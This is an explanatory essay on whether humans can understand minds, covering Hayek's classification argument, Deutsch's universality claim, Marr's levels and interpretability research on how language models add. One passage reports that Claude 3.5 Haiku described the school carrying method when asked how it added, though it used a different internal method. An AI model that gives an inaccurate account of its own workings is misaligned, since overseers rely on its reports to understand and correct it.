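# Can humans understand how minds work, and must an interpreter be more capable than the mind it interprets?

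## What it means to understand a mind

Philosophers and neuroscientists have long argued over whether people can understand how minds work. Engineers now face the same question, because they build AI systems whose inner workings nobody can fully explain. A related question is whether an interpreter must be more capable than the mind it interprets. The interpreter is the person, team or AI system trying to explain a mind, and the subject is the brain or machine under study.

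A well-known argument for pessimism is the physicist Emerson Pugh's remark that "if the human brain were so simple that we could understand it ..." O'Toole (2016), in *Modern Adage*, traced the line to *The Biological Origin of Human Values*, a 1977 book by Pugh's son George, who used it as a chapter epigraph and dated it in a footnote to around 1938. O'Toole found no earlier printed source, so the date depends on the son's memory. By 1980 other writers were crediting the biologist Lyall Watson, and Quotewise's *If the human brain were so simple that we could understand it* wrongly credits another Pugh, an IBM engineer who was a child in 1938.

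### The epigram as a claim

Let c be the complexity of a mind, meaning the length of the shortest full description of it, and let U(c) be the greatest complexity that a mind of complexity c can understand. Pugh's claim is then:

U(c) < c, for every c.

Make the brain simpler and c falls, but U(c) falls too and stays below it.

The inequality doesn't follow from the two claims that make Pugh's epigram persuasive, though both are probably true. The first is that complex things are hard to understand, so U(c) is finite. The second is that simpler minds understand less, so U(c) rises with c. If U(c) = c/2, Pugh is right. If U(c) = 2c, both claims still hold, yet every mind can understand itself and things up to twice as complex. If U(c) = c²/100, a mind of complexity 50 can understand things up to complexity 25, and a mind of complexity 200 can understand things up to 400. Pugh is then right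 about minds below 100 and wrong about minds above it, so the answer for humans depends on how complex our minds are. Showing that a mind can't understand itself, and not just that doing so is hard, takes a further argument about the shape of U(c), which the epigram doesn't supply.

The notation also rests on an unstated assumption that the interpreter's own complexity limits what it can understand. This ignores what notes, instruments, colleagues and a few centuries of work can add. The notation also represents understanding as a single thing.

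### Four achievements

The Sinclair Scientific, a pocket calculator that went on sale in 1974, shows how much the word "understand" covers. Clive Sinclair and the programmer Nigel Searle fit sines and logarithms onto a Texas Instruments chip that barely had room for plain arithmetic. Their method remained a mystery until Ken Shirriff worked it out from photographs of the chip, as he recounts in *Reversing Sinclair's amazing 1974 calculator hack*.

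Shirriff began by getting a full description of the chip's program. It is 320 instructions long, or 3,520 bits by the count in IEEE Spectrum's *This classic calculator was literally reverse engineered from the bare metal*. He could read the bits off the photographs, where a transistor meant a zero and a gap meant a one. Anyone could memorise those bits and still have no idea what they do. *An Analogy for Interpretability* raises the same puzzle about GPT-2, an early language model, by asking whether a person who memorised all its numbers would have interpreted it. The author's intuition is that they would not have, and most people would probably agree.

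It is possible to predict what a system will do without understanding it. Shirriff wrote a simulator that runs the calculator's own code, and *Sinclair Scientific Calculator Emulator* describes moving it onto a small hobbyist circuit board. When asked for four times the arctangent of 1, which should be pi, this copy shows 3.1440. Someone who builds the copy can predict the calculator's answers, including the wrong ones, without knowing why the calculator gives them.

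Understanding a kind of system in principle means knowing the general rules it works by, without being able to account for each thing a particular one does. The Sinclair chip can't multiply directly, so its program calculates 23 × 34 by adding 34 + 34 + 34 + 340 + 340. To find a sine, the program starts with a horizontal arrow and turns it in steps of 0.001 radians until it reaches the given angle. A person who knows this can explain why the sine of 1, which needs a thousand steps, takes about 7.5 seconds, while the sine of 0.1, which needs a hundred, takes less than a second.

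It doesn't explain why the calculator takes 1 minute 48 seconds to compute the arccosine of 0.0005 and then returns 0, when the answer should be about 1.5703. Explaining that requires detailed understanding, which means being able to say which parts of a particular system produce which behaviour and why. Shirriff could do this for the calculator. The arrow jumps from 1.570 radians, where its cosine is still too big for the loop to stop, to 1.571, where it has passed the vertical. The program's arithmetic has no negative numbers at that point, so a value that should fall just below zero wraps round to 999.99955 and the loop keeps running. After 9,999 turns the counter overflows, and the program ends up in the arctangent code and exits with a zero.

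Neuroscientists disagree in similar ways. Twelve of them gave their views for the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Will we ever understand the brain?* (2025), with answers ranging from "never" to "eventually". Arjun Bharioke said he would be satisfied with good guesses about what a given neuron will do next, but not with a replica of the brain. Pieter Goltstein thought that basic principles were certainly within reach, but not every detail at every level. Peter Dayan would settle for a coarse model if it led to mostly effective therapies. The optimists and pessimists disagree partly because they have different ideas of what counts as understanding the brain.

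### Marr's three levels

The vision scientist David Marr (1982) gave the standard account of what a complete explanation of an information-processing device contains. It has three levels, which he illustrated with a cash register. The first is what the device computes and why. A cash register adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't matter, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total as paying for them together, and a refund cancels a purchase. Marr pointed out that these conditions uniquely define addition. The second level is representation and algorithm, which covers how the device represents numbers (decimal, binary or Roman) and which steps it takes to add them. The third is the hardware. A child adding from right to left and a cash register built from transistors may follow the same algorithm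 on very different hardware.

The Sinclair Scientific and its expensive rival, the Hewlett-Packard HP-35, both compute sines, so they match at the top level. They differ one level down, because the HP-35 used a more elaborate method that gave 7 to 11 correct digits, while the Sinclair's gave three at best. Knowing what a system computes therefore doesn't tell us how it computes it. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) stress that these are levels of analysis, which are different ways of explaining the same system, not levels of size in which big parts contain small ones.

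Understanding a mind in principle mostly involves Marr's upper two levels. Understanding it in detail means linking all three levels for one particular machine, and Marr acknowledged that doing this completely might be impractical for a nervous system, or even for a large computer program.

### Neural networks and interpretability

Searle knew why he put each instruction where he did, but the makers of modern AI systems do not choose each detail of their programs. A neural network is a program made of many simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and, after a small adjustment, passes the total to other units. The weights determine what the network does, and a computer sets them through training. It feeds the network examples, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, adjusts every weight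 slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. A large language model is a network trained in this way to predict the next piece of a text. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that the company's engineers design the rules of training but not the specific behaviours that emerge.

*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) contrasts how well researchers understand the code that defines a network with how little they understand the trained network. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and researchers understand those lines well enough to teach them. After training, the same network consists of millions of weights. Its makers can inspect every weight and compute anything they like about the network, but Lillicrap and Kording wrote that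 neither they nor anyone they knew could say how it tells a cat from a dog. They had a full description of the network and could predict its output perfectly. They also understood how such a network is made, which is valuable but explains only indirectly how it works.

Interpretability studies what happens inside a trained AI system and why it produces its outputs. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) describes the field's mechanistic branch, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by its internal components and the computations they carry out. A circuit is a set of components responsible for one task. Researchers often check a proposed circuit with activation patching. They save a component's activity while the model works on one problem, insert it while the model works on another, and see whether the answer changes.

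Language models, like calculators, can do arithmetic. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three mid-sized models add two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the activity representing a number a is close to a fixed weighted sum of nine quantities: a itself, plus cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each T can be pictured as a dial that turns once every T numbers, and the models appear to add by turning these dials. For example, on the T = 10 dial, 36 is at position 6 and 59 is at position 9. Turning the dial 9 steps from position 6 brings it to 5, the last digit of 36 + 59 = 95.

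As a test, the two researchers patched in activity rebuilt from the nine quantities alone. In the model GPT-J, this had about 86 per cent of the effect of the real activity for addition, but only about 66 per cent for multiplying by 1.5, so the model probably uses some further structure there. The researchers understand the model's method well in principle, and they understand some of the detail. But the patching experiments used only problems that the models got right. GPT-J gets about one sum in five wrong, and these tests don't show why, whereas Shirriff could trace the Sinclair's mistakes to their causes.

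Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports a related finding in a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model uses two parallel paths, one that estimates the rough size of the answer and one that computes its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the standard school method of carrying the 1. A system can evidently do something without having an accurate account of how it does it. Anthropic also cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), published some months after both studies, still described a unified account of how language models do basic arithmetic as an open problem.

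### Capability and complexity

The claim that an interpreter must be "more than" its subject can mean that it must be more capable or more complex. Capability is the range of problems a system can solve and how well it solves them. Complexity, as defined above, is the length of the system's shortest full description.

A system's capability can be far out of proportion to the length of its shortest description. *An Analogy for Interpretability* describes a chess program that lists every possible game to its end and works backwards to the best move. No computer could run it, but the program fits in a paragraph and nothing could outplay it. A notebook of a million random digits, by contrast, has no description much shorter than itself and solves no problems. The chess program is also a problem for the U(c) notation, because its play is hard to follow even though its description is short. There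 are 20 possible first moves, 400 ways to play the first two and 8,902 ways to play the first three. To see why the program prefers one move, a person would have to hold the whole tree of possible games in mind.

Real networks can gain capability while losing complexity. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses "grokking", in which a network that has long seemed only to memorise its examples suddenly starts to handle new ones. The network's description typically gets shorter as this happens, because a general rule takes less space than a list of cases. But people also know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and as Lillicrap and Kording argue, such facts can't be derived from a principle. A system that matches people across many tasks has to store many such facts, so broad capability probably brings complexity,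 even if the more capable of two systems need not be the more complex.

### Three claims

Sceptics about understanding minds tend to hold one of three positions, here from weakest to strongest:

1. No mind can fully understand itself.
2. No mind can fully understand its equal, that is, any mind as complex as itself. This is the self-understanding limit.
3. Only a more capable mind can interpret a mind.

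*Book Review I Am a Strange Loop* (2025) quotes the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter making the weakest claim, that human nature itself keeps people from fully understanding human nature. Even if he is right, two people might each fully understand the other while neither understood herself. The self-understanding limit rules out that possibility. Pugh's inequality amounts to the same limit, and the economist Friedrich Hayek argued for it at length. The physicist David Deutsch, by contrast, holds that humans can understand anything that can be explained.

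The claim that only a more capable mind can interpret a mind is about capability rather than complexity. It also drops the word "fully", so it implies that an equal could not produce even a useful partial explanation. It is the strongest of the three claims only when the two minds match in both capability and complexity. If they are equally complex but one is more capable, this claim allows the more capable one to interpret the other, while the self-understanding limit still rules out full understanding. Lillicrap and Kording raised a version of the claim as a possibility, suggesting that perhaps humans can never understand a network that has learned a complex task, but some future superhuman AI could. Neither the Sinclair calculator nor GPT-J can settle this, because neither is as capable overall as the people who took it apart. The calculator beats most people at long division but has a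 very narrow range, and GPT-J gets a fifth of its two-digit sums wrong.

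## The view that no mind can fully understand its equal

Friedrich Hayek tried to prove that a mind can't fully understand itself, a claim that had been stated as an epigram. His book *The Sensory Order* (Hayek, 1952) built on a paper he had written as a student in Vienna about thirty years earlier. In *The Road to Servomechanisms*, Oliva (2015) traces how much the book also took from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Hayek treated the brain as a physical device that differs from an automatic pilot mainly in being far more complex, so this limit doesn't require the mind to contain any special substance. Lewis (2017) describes Hayek's main argument against reducing mind to physics as computational.

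### From explaining to classifying

The argument has three premises:

1. Explaining a thing means building a model of it.
2. Building a model means classifying.
3. A classifier must be more complex than whatever it classifies.

If all three are true, the self-understanding limit follows.

The first premise is easy to accept. Someone who can explain a pendulum clock has something in her head that works like the clock, so she can say which parts turn the hands and what would happen if the pendulum were longer.

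The second premise depends on Hayek's theory of the brain. A model needs parts whose behaviour is already known, such as the string and pulleys in a toy crane. Hayek thought that in the brain these parts are nerve impulses, and that what an impulse stands for depends on which further impulses it sets off when it occurs alongside various others. Impulses with the same effects belong to the same class. A mental model is a group of impulses that the brain classifies together, and the model's prediction is the further impulses the group produces.

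Hayek supports the third premise with a counting argument. For example, a machine that sorts parcels by three yes-or-no properties (heavy, fragile, going abroad) needs a different response for each of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of parcel, while any one parcel has only three properties. With n properties there are 2ⁿ kinds, or 1,024 for ten properties and 1,048,576 for twenty. Hayek measures the parcel's complexity by its number of properties and the sorter's by its number of responses, so the sorter is always more complex than the parcel.

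The objects to be sorted could also be sorters themselves. If each sorter sends every kind of parcel either by air or by road, two three-property sorters can differ in how they treat any of the eight kinds. A sorter is therefore an object with eight yes-or-no properties, and there are 2⁸ = 256 possible sorters. A machine that could tell them all apart would need 256 responses, and a three-property sorter has only eight. The bigger machine couldn't tell apart all machines of its own size either, because there are 2²⁵⁶ possible ones, roughly a 1 followed by 77 zeros. Hayek concluded that a brain of a higher order might explain ours, but that neither it nor the next one up could explain itself.

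He also gave an argument that does not depend on counting. A full account of how the mind pictures the world would have to include an account of that picture, then an account of that account, and so on without end. He called the idea of a mind explaining itself "a logical contradiction", and he saw it as a generalised case of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, as the blog post *but our brain can’t understand the picture* (2020) notes. But this regress starts only when a mind tries to explain itself, so the limit on self-understanding, which also applies to understanding a mind's equals, must rest on the counting argument.

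### Listing cases or finding a rule

Hayek measures the parcel and the sorter in different ways. A sorter with ten lamps, one for each property of the parcel, can show 1,024 patterns. The parcel and the sorter are equal whether we compare properties with lamps (ten of each) or possible kinds of parcel with possible patterns of lamps (1,024 of each). The sorter has more parts than the parcel has properties only if it needs a separate part for every kind of parcel, such as 1,024 pigeonholes.

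One of Hayek's own illustrations, a calculating machine that can show no number above 999,999,999, shows the difference. There are 500,000,000 pairs of different numbers that add up to 999,999,999, another 499,999,999 pairs that add up to 999,999,998, and so on down, so the machine can do far more sums than it can count. The total for pairs of different numbers is 250,000,000,000,000,000, which won't fit on the display. But it can also be written as 500,000,000 squared, which is short and easy to grasp.

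Hayek relies on this kind of saving elsewhere in the book. Suppose there are ten events each of types A, B and C, and any combination of one event from each type always leads to the same result. An animal that learned every combination separately would need 1,000 lessons. If it already treats the events within each type as equivalent, it needs only one.

A defender of Hayek could replace the counting argument with one about capacity. Hayek says earlier in the book that a structure containing a model must be more complex than the model, so a brain can't hold a part-by-part model of an equal brain and have anything left to think with. This seems right for a part-by-part model, but a compressed model might fit, because a brain may have more capacity than its own shortest description would fill. A blank notebook, for example, is easy to describe but can hold something complicated.

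The defender can reply that most things don't compress. Rao (2025) points out in *The Limits of AI Explainability* that at most 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 functions can have a description of k bits or fewer, because there are only that many programs of that length. A ten-property sorter is a list of 1,024 choices between air and road, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible sorters, and fewer than one in eight million has a description of 1,000 bits or less. But brains aren't random picks from the possible brains. Evolution and a fairly orderly world shaped them, so they probably compress to some extent, though the arbitrary facts that people remember probably don't. How much is left after compression depends on facts about brains that can't be worked out from Hayek's counting argument.

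### One brain or many

Hayek's conclusion concerns what people can explain "by means of the same brain". But nobody studies the brain with one unaided brain, and Hayek himself wrote that language lets a person organize new experience using what earlier generations learned. Marsh (2010), in *Hayek*, finds it paradoxical that knowledge can become less incomplete only by becoming more dispersed.

By Hayek's own measure, a team of sorters can be complex enough to classify sorters like its members. One ten-property sorter has 1,024 possible responses, and two together have 1,024². A team of 103 has more than 2¹⁰²⁴, which is enough to tell apart every possible ten-property sorter. A defender of Hayek can reply that the required team grows quickly with the number of properties. For forty-property sorters, it would need about 27 billion members, more than three times the number of people alive. But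 a written list of all the choices one forty-property sorter makes takes up only about 137 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card.

The defender has a better argument, because a memory card stores the record without understanding it. Each member of the team reads only part of the record, and nobody has the whole explanation in her head. Marsh's account also suggests that the job may be bigger than it looks, because society shapes much of a person's mind. A full explanation of one person might therefore have to cover a good deal outside that person.

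This defence is strong if the interpreter has to be a single person. Hayek's proof doesn't rule out a team, though, because he always allowed that something more complex than a brain might explain a brain. By his argument, the team still couldn't fully explain itself.

### Explanation of the principle

Hayek thought people could still reach what he called an "explanation of the principle" of how minds work, which is much the same as understanding them in principle. Most of us know how clockwork turns a clock's hands at a steady rate, but we couldn't say from that alone how fast a particular clock will run or where its hands will be at a given moment. Similarly, a physicist can know exactly how waves form on water and still be unable to predict the shape of one wave at one spot on the ocean. Hayek offered his own theory of the brain as an explanation of this kind, and said he cared more about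 its general form than about whether every detail was correct.

According to Hayek, psychology can still work out what sort of physical process could produce a mental order. It can also use what people know of their own minds to understand others, and even to predict them to some degree. But he thought it could not replace a particular thought with a description of nerve impulses. A mental event gets its character from its relations to all the others, so a full physical account of one would require a full physical account of all of them. He therefore expected people to go on using mental terms permanently, even though he believed that the same forces operate in minds as in the rest of nature.

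He made one more exception, which he admitted sounds paradoxical. People who know the principle might build a machine that reproduces a brain and predicts what it will do, just as they build calculators to get answers they don't already have.

The weak point in this argument is Hayek's claim that mental processes can't be explained one at a time. By his own account, explaining the principle and explaining the detail differ in degree, and in most subjects people can add detail to a model until it matches whatever feature they care about. Research on language models suggests that this can work for something a little like a mind. Kantamneni and Tegmark explained much of how GPT-J adds two numbers while leaving almost everything else about the model unexplained. If brains are similar, Hayek's limit applies only to explanations that leave nothing out, which medicine and engineering rarely need.

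The best defence of this view is that nobody knows in advance which details are safe to leave out. In Nautilus' *Neuroscience's Existential Crisis* (2021), Andrew Saxe, a computational neuroscientist at Oxford, says that neuroscientists don't know which level of detail is important and that their intuitions about it vary wildly. Some think a single neuron may be a network in its own right. Similarly, the causes of GPT-J's wrong answers could lie in parts of the model that Kantamneni and Tegmark had no reason to examine. This is a serious practical problem, but it is far from the impossibility that Hayek set out to prove.

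### Yampolskiy's trade-off

*Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) applies a similar argument to AI. Yampolskiy imagines a mortgage lender whose neural network weighs 100 facts about each applicant. The lender could explain a refusal by listing all 100 facts and their weights, which would be accurate but useless to the applicant. It could instead name the two facts that mattered most. The applicant would understand that explanation, but it would omit the other 98 facts, without which the decision might have been different. Yampolskiy concludes that the more accurate an explanation is, the harder it is to understand, and that no non-trivial explanation can be both accurate and understandable.

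Yampolskiy supports this by comparing explanation to lossless compression, since a useful explanation has to be shorter than the full model without losing anything relevant to the decision. No method can shorten every file, because there are 2ᴺ files of N bits and only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter ones. Like the counting argument that helped Hayek's defender, this proves that some files can't be compressed but doesn't show that the decisions of any actual AI are among them. Yampolskiy replies that an AI limited to explainable decisions would have to pass up better ones. That's plausible for some tasks, but he gives no way to tell which.

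His own chess example suggests the opposite. A superhuman program can justify a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. That explanation is accurate, and a strong player could follow it. It shows why the move is right but not how the program found it, so whether it is complete depends on which the player wanted to know.

In a tighter version of the argument, Rao proves that any explanation less complex than the model must differ from it on at least one input. Otherwise the explanation would be a shorter full description of what the model does. The proof is sound, but it doesn't establish how often the explanation is wrong, which could be on one input in a trillion or on half of them. Rao also shows that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to hold in one region of inputs. Such an explanation may be enough for a rejected applicant, who mostly wants to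 know about cases close to her own.

A more capable interpreter would still face Yampolskiy's trade-off. He says that if another AI asked for the explanation, it too would get either a simplification or a copy of the network. It might cope with a longer explanation than a person could, but the exact explanation would be just as long. He argues separately that some ideas may demand more intelligence than any human has. He suggests that anything requiring an IQ above 250 would be out of reach, since nobody has ever scored that high, but he doesn't name an idea that requires it. He also cites a theorem by Charlesworth about whether an agent can comprehend itself.

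### Minds, weather and economies

Very little in these arguments is specific to minds. Hayek thought the limits in meteorology were practical and scientists could keep pushing them back, while the limit on explaining the brain was absolute. But his third premise is only about complexity. If it's true, it applies to any weather system as complex as a brain, and it certainly applies to an economy, which contains millions of brains. Yampolskiy accepts this kind of consequence and says incomprehensibility applies to science and social life as well as to AI.

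Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, trace the difficulty of fully explaining an AI to the complexity of its task rather than to the AI itself. They prove that a measure of the AI's error in predicting the right outputs, plus the length of a completely faithful explanation of the AI, must be at least the complexity of those outputs given the inputs, apart from some small terms. A completely faithful explanation of an AI that performs well in a complicated world must therefore be long, however the AI was built. They recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining the parts that matter for the job at hand. Weather forecasters already work in much this way, and few people conclude that humans cannot understand the weather.

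Meteorologists can catch up with the atmosphere's complexity by buying a bigger computer, because doing so doesn't make the atmosphere more complex. But a mind that grows in order to explain itself also has more to explain. This supports Hayek's idea of an absolute limit, but only for self-explanation. An interpreter studying somebody else's brain or an AI system can add colleagues and computers while the subject stays as it is.

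### How neuroscientists put the worry

Jeff Lichtman, a Harvard neuroscientist, maps the connections between nerve cells. His team photographs 30-nanometre-thick slices of brain tissue with an electron microscope and uses neural networks to trace each cell from one slice to the next. A full wiring diagram of a mouse brain would take up about two exabytes, at least 20,000 times the estimated size of all the books ever written. When the neuroscientist Grigori Guitchounts asked him for Nautilus whether a complete diagram would bring a full understanding of the brain, Lichtman said no. He compared the question to asking whether someone understands New York City. The data may all be available, he said, but too much is going on at once for anyone to hold it in their head or put it into words. He would rather describe the brain first, as astronomers describe the sky with the Hubble telescope, and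 form hypotheses afterwards.

*Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain* (2026) similarly argues that a complete mathematical understanding of the brain may never be possible, because researchers lose sight of the small circuits when they group neurons into populations, and can't see what the whole brain is doing when they concentrate on the small circuits. Like Lichtman's comparison with New York, this concern is about size and would apply to anything with that many interacting parts.

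Lichtman comes closer to Hayek when he suggests "that no machine can have an output more sophisticated than itself". If sophistication means complexity, this is roughly true of a machine that runs with no input, because a description of the machine also specifies its output. But brains constantly take in information, and what a scientist writes can draw on what she reads and observes as well as on what is already in her brain.

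The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and researchers have had its complete wiring diagram for decades, yet they still can't fully explain how those connections produce its behaviour. A human brain is enormously more complex than a worm's, so a limit on understanding one's equal can't explain this difficulty. One likely reason is missing data, since a wiring diagram doesn't record the cells' electrical activity.

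Lichtman also has an argument about capability that doesn't depend on complexity in this sense. He says nobody expects a dog to understand everything, because its brain is small, and he asks why we should be able to when our brains are only a little bigger. This argument would still apply if any brain could be described on a single page, because a dog couldn't read the description.

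## The view that humans can understand any mind

David Deutsch, a physicist who helped found the field of quantum computing, claims that humans can explain anything that can be explained. A mind is part of the physical world, so if its workings have an explanation and Deutsch is right, people can find it, however capable the mind is. The astrophysicist Martin Rees has speculated that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's, a comparison similar to Lichtman's point about dogs. Deutsch rejects Rees's comparison in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011).

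### Deutsch's argument

In The Transmitter's *The limits of neuroscience*, the neuroscientist Mark Humphries sets out Deutsch's demanding standard for explanations. A good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that it stops working if someone changes its details. Ancient peoples attributed the seasons to gods, but any other gods would have explained them equally well. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted. Without the tilt there would be no seasons, and no reason for Australia to have summer while Europe has winter.

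If an alien or an AI understands something that no human does, Deutsch thinks humans may lack only speed or memory. They can overcome that with tools, as they have for centuries with pencil and paper. Any other obstacle would, in his view, mean that part of the world is inexplicable, and he regards believing this as no better than believing in the supernatural. If we accept a realm that only superhumans can explain, he says, we might as well have kept the myth of Persephone.

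The claim about tools rests on universality. A computer is universal if, with enough time and memory, it can run any program that another computer can run. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that one simple machine can do this by reading a description of another machine and carrying out its steps one at a time. Deutsch told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in *David Deutsch* that brains are universal too, so the only limits on the programs they can run are speed and memory, and people can add to both.

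But the aliens might have special hardware for concepts that we lack. Deutsch replies by imagining someone born without the part of the brain that handles love, or mathematical insight. That part affects the rest of the brain only through electrical signals and chemicals, so a device that worked out which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust could do the same job. The person would then be able to love.

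### From computing to explaining

Deutsch recognizes that being able to run a program isn't the same as being able to explain something. He told Patel that his argument has two parts, one about hardware and one about software, and his book treats a universal explainer as more than a universal computer. The theory of computation supports the hardware part, but the software part needs separate support.

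One argument for this view is Deutsch's charge that placing something beyond human understanding amounts to believing in the supernatural. The charge is unclear about who must be able to do the explaining. Chimpanzees can't understand quantum theory, but that doesn't make electrons supernatural. Deutsch could answer that chimpanzees don't explain anything, so the only distinction that matters is between creatures that explain and creatures that don't. His charge does have some force as advice. People could once have declared the seasons or infectious disease beyond human understanding, and they would have been wrong to stop looking. But having a good reason to keep looking for an explanation doesn't guarantee finding one.

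The view also rests on a guess about how human abilities arose. In the book, Deutsch concedes that there could be several levels of universality between ordinary thinking machines and universal explainers. He says that the relevant abilities seem to have arrived in humans in a single jump and that he knows of no plausible argument for separate levels, so he "tentatively" assumes there are none.

Deutsch argues for the universality of computation but mostly assumes the universality of explanation. His view depends heavily on this assumption, as his remarks to Patel about apes show. He guessed that an ape could run a human mind if someone rewired its neurons to hold the program. Apes have much less memory than humans, but he thinks people never use all of theirs. On this view, humans differ from apes in their program rather than their hardware, and Turing's result doesn't show whether that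 program can produce every explanation.

### Egan's threshold and Aaronson's ceiling

The science fiction writer Greg Egan took a similar view in Russell Blackford's *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009). He believes humans have crossed a threshold that puts them on an equal footing with any other being capable of abstract reasoning. He said that if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day, his 1988 Amiga could do anything his 2008 iMac could, except respond to events in real time. He suspects something similar holds for minds. Billion-year-old aliens would know a great deal that we don't, but we could understand it with enough patience and "a very large notebook".

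In the full interview on his website, Egan also says that advanced science mostly involves fairly simple manipulations of unfamiliar ideas, and that plenty of card games have more complicated rules than tensor calculus, the mathematics of general relativity. If hard ideas always break down into easy steps, anyone who can manage the steps can eventually understand the ideas.

In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson disputes the claim that future AIs will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to dogs. He compares it to a mistaken intuition about computers. A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. If one with ten states checks that every opening bracket in a text has a closing one, it can keep track of at most nine open brackets. With an unlimited notebook, it can become a Turing machine, which can keep track of any number. Aaronson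 points out that computational power has a ceiling. Above a certain threshold, every machine can simulate every other, if slowly, so it would be wrong to expect a third kind of machine as far beyond Turing machines as they are beyond finite automata.

Aaronson concludes that we could follow the history made by much faster minds, but only in extreme slow motion. If an AI thought 10,000 times as fast as a person, we would need about 27 years to follow one day of its thinking. He has also conjectured that a reasonably intelligent human could understand any possible AI perfectly well if it were slowed down enough, though the factor might be something like 10²⁰. At that rate, one second of the AI's thinking would take about 3 trillion years to follow, over 200 times the age of the universe.

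Egan and Aaronson both rely on a comparison with computers, but even very simple systems can be universal computers. For that reason, Stephen Wolfram says in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* that there wouldn't be much to discuss if the question were about computation in general. He asks instead what new kinds of ability might come with more than the roughly 100 trillion connections in a human brain, and notes that artificial networks seem to have passed a series of thresholds as they grew.

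Some universal machines need only about two dozen rules. An endlessly patient dog trained to follow those rules on an endless tape could run any program, including one that does calculus. Few people would say the dog understood calculus. A commenter on Blackford's post made much the same objection using earthworms, which have neurons and senses as we do. Egan can reply that people know what their steps are for and the dog doesn't. That's a fair reply, but it makes understanding the threshold, and the theorems about computers don't cover understanding.

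### Six thousand years per word

The same problem arises when a person does the computing. A language model with 100 billion weights does about one multiplication and one addition per weight for each word it produces, or 2 × 10¹¹ steps. A year has about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds. Someone who did one step a second and never slept would need

2 × 10¹¹ ÷ (3.16 × 10⁷) ≈ 6,300 years

for each word, and about 630,000 years for a reply of 100 words. The weights alone, printed 500 to a side, would make a stack of paper 10 kilometres high.

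Universality guarantees that the person could do this, given enough time and paper. But after the 6,300 years they might not even know that the numbers had anything to do with language. They would be no better off than someone who had built a working copy of the Sinclair calculator. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 with his Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Some critics say that the man and rulebook together understand Chinese, but even if they're right, the man himself still doesn't. Likewise, if someone simulated one of Egan's aliens by hand, the notebooks might contain understanding somewhere, but the person would still have to get it out of them.

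Working faster would not help the person understand the network. A computer can do the same arithmetic in a fraction of a second, and whoever reads the resulting word still has no idea why the network produced it.

Deutsch could accept all of this and reply that the person has run a program but hasn't yet tried to explain anything. To explain the network, they would have to guess what its parts do, test the guesses and throw out the bad ones, leaving the arithmetic to a computer. Kantamneni and Tegmark worked this way when they found the dials that GPT-J uses for addition, and they didn't have to follow every multiplication. This is a good answer, but it depends on people being able to come up with the right guesses for every network, and universality of computation doesn't settle whether they can.

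Another commenter on *Interview with Greg Egan* raised the problem of working memory, which limits how many parts of a complex relationship a person can consider at once. A notebook gives a person more storage but doesn't increase that number. People often get around the limit by finding a concept that combines many parts into one, as Hayek's animal did when it replaced 1,000 lessons with a single one. But some network might have thousands of parts that make sense only together, with no concept that combines them, and a bigger notebook wouldn't help much with understanding it.

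Deutsch could suggest wiring the extra memory directly into the interpreter's brain. That might work, but the interpreter would no longer be an ordinary human, and by Deutsch's own account, enough rewiring would also let an ape interpret the mind.

### Chimpanzees, mice and armadillos

The science journalist John Horgan sides with Rees in the Scientific American article *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* He argues that natural selection designed us to reproduce, not to understand black holes. He thinks physics is already running into our limits, because physicists accept quantum mechanics for its accurate predictions rather than because it makes sense to them. Deutsch says quantum mechanics makes perfect sense if every possible path of a particle really happens, each in a different universe, but Horgan says very few other physicists find that compelling.

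The evolutionary argument doesn't prove much, because humans discovered quantum mechanics without having evolved to do so. The point about physicists is stronger, but a physicist baffled by quantum mechanics is in a very different position from a chimpanzee. The physicist can still state the theory, calculate with it and notice when a colleague gets it wrong.

The linguist Noam Chomsky thinks any mind with abilities also has limits. He distinguishes problems, which people can solve at least in principle, from mysteries, which they can't. His example is a maze that a mouse will never learn because the correct path depends on prime numbers. The mouse might have to turn right at the second, third, fifth and seventh junctions, for instance, and left at the others. Chomsky argues that a mind needs built-in structure to learn anything, and that this structure inevitably favours some ideas over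 others. That's plausible, but a mind that finds some ideas unnatural can sometimes reach them by a slower route. People have no instinct for prime numbers, for example, but can find them by trial division. Chomsky's argument gives us reason to expect that some questions are mysteries, but we can't use it to identify them.

The philosopher Colin McGinn calls a type of mind cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can't enable it to grasp that property or theory. Humphries gives the example of an armadillo, which could never learn mathematics however hard it tried. Closure is relative to the type of mind, so humans may be able to grasp what armadillos can't.

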